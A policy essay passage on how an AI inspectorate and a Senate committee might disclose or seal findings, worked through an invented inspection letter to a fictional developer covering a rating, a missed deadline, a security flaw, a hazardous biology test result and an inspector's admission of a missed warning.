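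A developer can punish its inspectors without expelling them by showing them less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. METR and Redwood described their access as deep, and they may have received it partly in exchange for accepting restrictions on what they could publish. If a committee published everything it found, developers might show it less next time.

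Secrecy can also hide the inspector's own mistakes. An AI inspectorate with a critical internal review, like the OCC's after the London Whale losses, would have an incentive to call the review sensitive. Some of it might be, but outsiders couldn't tell how much.

Disclosure rules should give the most protection to what a developer's staff volunteer, especially about near misses, and the least to records of what inspectors knew and did. An inspectorate should never make the final decision on whether to seal a document about its own performance. It should also have to record its reasons when it drops a concern, since inspectors who fear embarrassment may otherwise write nothing down.

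### An invented inspection letter

Suppose a federal inspectorate writes to Larkfield AI, an imaginary developer. After a break-in at the company, a Senate committee asks for the inspectorate's file. It contains five items, the last of which is an internal email attached to the inspectorate's copy of the letter:

- an overall rating of 4, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst)
- a missed deadline, because Larkfield promised to limit staff access to its best model by 1 March and had not done so by 1 May
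- a security flaw that could let an outsider copy the model's weights
- a hazardous test result, in which the model, with its safeguards off, gave accurate help with one step in making a dangerous virus in 9 of 30 attempts
- an inspector's email that reads, "The February logs showed this flaw and I did not follow it up."

The committee can publish an item, summarise it, or seal it, which means keeping a copy and citing it without releasing the text. It can also agree that the inspectorate should withhold the item, so that the committee never holds a copy.

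The inspection body should publish the rating, with the date and an explanation of the scale. Larkfield may lose some customers but, unlike a bank, it will not face a run. The main drawback is that developers will argue harder over public ratings, and inspectors may start giving everyone a 3. Publishing some of the reasons makes such leniency harder, because a mild rating looks odd beside severe criticism.

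The public report should also include the missed deadline and Larkfield's explanation. But if too many employees can still access the model, the committee should say only that Larkfield missed a security deadline by two months. If the report said the deadline was for restricting employee access, thieves would know whose accounts to attack. The committee can add that detail once the inspectorate confirms that Larkfield has restricted access.

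The committee should keep the details of the security flaw sealed for now. It can tell the public that the letter contains a serious security finding and, after 90 days, whether the flaw is still open. When the inspectorate has verified the repair, a short summary can explain what kind of flaw it was and how long it lasted, leaving out the steps for exploiting it, which readers do not need.

For the virus test, the committee should summarise the result and let the inspectorate withhold the questions and answers. Staff with suitable expertise can read them at the inspectorate to check that the summary is fair. The summary should mention that the safeguards were off during the test, and whether they blocked the same questions when they were on.

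Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes public assessments that verify or falsify developers' safety claims, and that approach would work well here. If Larkfield had claimed that its model could not give such help, the committee could report the claim as false without publishing a recipe.

The committee should publish the email, because it may be the only evidence that the inspectorate had a warning in February. Publication might make other inspectors more careful about what they write, but this email admits a past failure rather than giving advice about a future decision. The committee can leave out the inspector's name and any technical detail about the flaw. An inspector general should decide what to black out, because the inspectorate could use a real security risk as an excuse to hide its own mistake. The committee should also ask how many companies the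 inspector was covering and whether anyone else was supposed to read the logs.
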